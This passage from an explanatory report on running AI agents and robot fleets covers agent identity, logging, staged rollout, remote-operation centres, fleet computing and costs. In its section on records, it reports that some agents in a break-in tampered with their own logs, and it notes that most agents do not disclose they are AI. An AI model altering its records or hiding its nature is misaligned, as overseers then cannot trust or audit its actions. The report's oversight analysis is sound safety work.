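An ID could carry certificates, for example about the agent's tools or how much autonomy it has. But certificates can mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found websites with a privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it. IDs also threaten privacy, since a leak could expose users or help attackers choose targets.

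Adoption has been slow since that paper appeared. According to Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online*, the *2025 AI Agent Index* found that 21 of 30 agents didn't disclose by default that they were AI, and only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. DataDome, which sells bot protection, reports that 80% of agents identify themselves with a line of text, which an impostor can copy. Newer methods such as Web Bot Auth use cryptographic proof instead.

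Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should outlast a single task, and how to issue and revoke keys. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a talk on next steps scheduled for 10 November. The same month, identifying agents was a recurring theme at a meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, according to Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026).

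*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent to its owner's account without requiring every agent to register. An investigator puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that text. Detection was nearly perfect when owners weren't trying to hide, and a second version also withstood attempts to paraphrase or filter the text. But the method depends on the supplier's records, so it would probably fail for an open model running on the owner's own computer.

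### Records and undoing

A useful log lists every tool call with its inputs, result and time, along with the versions of the model and scaffold. It should be stored where the agent can't edit it, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tampered with their records. Public information was often not enough to establish whether companies monitor individual runs of enterprise agents, according to Digital Commerce 360's (2026) report on the index.

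Investigators need a robot's camera images and force readings as well as its command log, because the same command can lift a cup one time and miss it the next. Making these recordings in homes raises privacy problems. If people help the robot, investigators need records of that help too. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that it records each remote-assistance session and links it to the staff member's account.

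Version control keeps earlier versions of files and backups keep separate copies of data, but neither helps much if the agent has permission to delete them. Outside the computer, undoing an action depends on other people's rules. Banks can cancel fraudulent payments, but merchants may resist because they need to know which sales are final. Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversal could make developers and users careless, and suggest insurance in which users bear part of the cost. For physical harm, they suggest prevention or compensation rather than reversal.

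### Staged rollout with rollback

A new version can introduce new errors, so a careful operator releases it gradually:

1. Save the model, prompts, tools and permissions as one package, because a change to any of them can alter the agent's behaviour.
2. Run the package on recorded tasks, in a sandbox or in a simulator.
3. Let it propose actions on live tasks while the old version acts.
4. Give it control of a few users' tasks or a few robots.
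5. Extend it to everyone in steps, and return to the old package if failures exceed a limit set in advance.

The fourth step takes much longer with robots. To tell a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate, an operator needs about 2,300 attempts with each version, assuming a standard statistical test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular software agent might make that many attempts in minutes. Two robots making 60 picks an hour each would need about 19 hours for each version, and rare serious failures would take far longer to show up.

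*Physical AI* separates releasing a new model from activating it on a robot, so the operator can delay activation until the robot is standing safely and holding nothing. The robot may also need new tests after a repair, because a replacement gripper can invalidate what it has learned.

A strict rule for accepting changes to an agent's scaffold is worthwhile. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which accepting every proposed revision made a scaffold worse, while keeping only those that beat the current version improved its results on new tasks. Rolling back a change restores the old version, but it doesn't repair anything the new one broke.

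### A remote-operation centre

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, Human Progress reports, though they have since relaxed the rule.

Waymo's staff work from a shared pool instead of watching particular cars. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it may need to go around. The system passes the request to a free staff member certified for that type of problem. The staff member answers a question or suggests a path, which the car checks against its surroundings and can reject. The exchange usually takes seconds, and in most cases the car resolves the problem before anyone answers.

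Each staff account at the centre is also limited to the functions its holder is certified for, and staff can't change those settings. Waymo runs four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, so that others can take over if one fails. If a car loses its connection, it can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over.

The typical one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds from Waymo's US centres and 250 from those abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels seven metres before the operator's reply arrives, not counting thinking time. That delay is tolerable for advising a stopped car but not for steering a moving one. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a threshold for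 remote advice. Tesla allows its staff to drive cars remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. The car's ability to reject bad advice is therefore not a complete safeguard.

None of the seven companies in the investigation disclosed how often people help their cars, but Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. Remote staff can therefore spend no more than about 106 seconds per ride on average. That is enough time for several short requests on every ride, so we can't conclude from the ratio of cars to staff that requests are rare.

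The number of robots one operator can support depends on how often they need help and for how long. If a robot works for an average time $T$ between requests, each request takes time $h$, and the operator spends a share $u$ of their time helping, then

$$N = u\,\frac{T+h}{h}$$

With $u = 0.5$, one person could support about 14 robots like Ultra's order-packing robot, if "96.4% autonomy" means that people control it 3.6% of the time. Habilis-β needs help every 137 seconds, so one person could support only one or two such robots if each request took a minute.

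The operator needs spare time because requests overlap. If requests arrive at random and one operator is busy half the time, about half the requests have to wait. With ten operators in a shared pool, each busy half the time, only about 4% have to wait. A power cut that disabled traffic lights across a city could overwhelm even a large pool, because many cars would send requests at once.

The same formula applies to people who approve software agents' actions. A late approval usually only delays the work, so a company can let the queue grow. The greater danger is that people will approve actions without checking them, which Chan and colleagues warn is more likely when alerts are too frequent or too complex.

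### Computing for a fleet of robots

A robot's model can run on the robot, on a nearby server or in a distant data centre. An on-board computer works without a network, but it adds weight and drains the battery. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that on-board computing can shorten a robot's operating time by up to 45%. With a 45% cut, a robot that could otherwise work for four hours would stop after a little over two.

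Robion lets robots in a factory share a server over Wi-Fi. A vision-language-action model first interprets the images, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates movements, which depends more on memory speed. Robion runs the first stage for some robots while it runs the second for others, and reserves part of the graphics processor so that the second stage never waits for the first. It handles the request with the nearest deadline first.

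The team set each deadline at the time an on-board computer would need, between 50 and 156 milliseconds depending on the model. One graphics processor served an average of 20 robots while meeting at least 98% of deadlines, about 1.5 times as many robots as when both stages ran as a single process. A server with four processors handled eight models and up to 64 robots. With 24 robots per model, a cloud connection reduced the share of deadlines met by 18–24%.

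These tests used real processors but simulated robots, each sending two requests a second. A robot that misses 2% of its deadlines at that rate gets a late reply about every 25 seconds. Each time, the robot must have enough planned movement left to continue, or be able to pause safely. Sharing a server also means one fault could stop 64 robots.

*ROSA* (2026), a similar system, raised the calculated productivity of a robot factory to 2.4 times that of a simpler shared system and 12 times that of a system with dedicated processors. The team also ran it on a real arm that put tools in a bucket while another model checked whether a person had come too close. That check is a useful extra precaution, but a protective stop shouldn't depend on a wireless connection.

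### Batteries, repairs and calibration

Humanoid robots run for 90 minutes to five hours on a charge, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026). Figure's current model has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery and charges at 2 kilowatts through its feet, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes. If it works for five hours between charges, it is available 81% of the time, and a factory needs five robots to keep four workstations filled. In Figure's 24-hour demonstration, the robots ran for three to four hours on a charge. At that rate, a factory would need about four robots for every three workstations.

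Repairs also take robots out of service, and the wait for a part can last longer than the repair. Suppose a robot that works around the clock breaks down every 500 hours. If a technician has the part and fixes the robot in four hours, it is available 99% of the time. If the part takes two weeks to arrive, availability falls to 60%.

Some faults can be fixed without replacing a part. An overheated motor may switch off until someone restarts it. A robot whose camera has been knocked can detect an object correctly and still miss it, so an operator has to check the alignment of cameras and joints regularly. Waymo told Senator Markey that the workforce behind its cars includes mechanics, electricians and cleaners, and that its remote staff are a relatively small part of it.

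### What does one more agent cost?

Each additional software agent needs computing time, permissions and some of a reviewer's attention. An additional robot also needs a body, and its costs are spread differently. The table gives estimates for some of these costs per hour of work, assuming equipment lasts three years at 16 hours a day, electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a remote operator earns $20 an hour.

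| Item | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| On-board computer ($5,500) | 31 cents |
| One-twentieth of a $16,000 server processor | 5 cents |
| Electricity for Figure's humanoid | 7 cents |
| Remote help, at 96.4% autonomy | $1.40 |
| Remote help, one minute every 137 seconds of work | $12 |
| Each $10,000 of the robot's price | 57 cents |

The equipment prices, from Adamopoulos and colleagues, leave out the rest of the server. The estimates also omit repairs, floor space and insurance, for which comparable figures are scarce. Even so, they suggest that for a robot with a small, specialised model, human help can easily cost more than computing.

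The balance changes if a large language model steers the robot. In Playground's tests with real robots, an attempt took about three minutes and cost $11.50 in computing, or about $230 an hour. A software agent may run an equally expensive model, but it costs little when idle, whereas an idle robot still takes up space and loses value.
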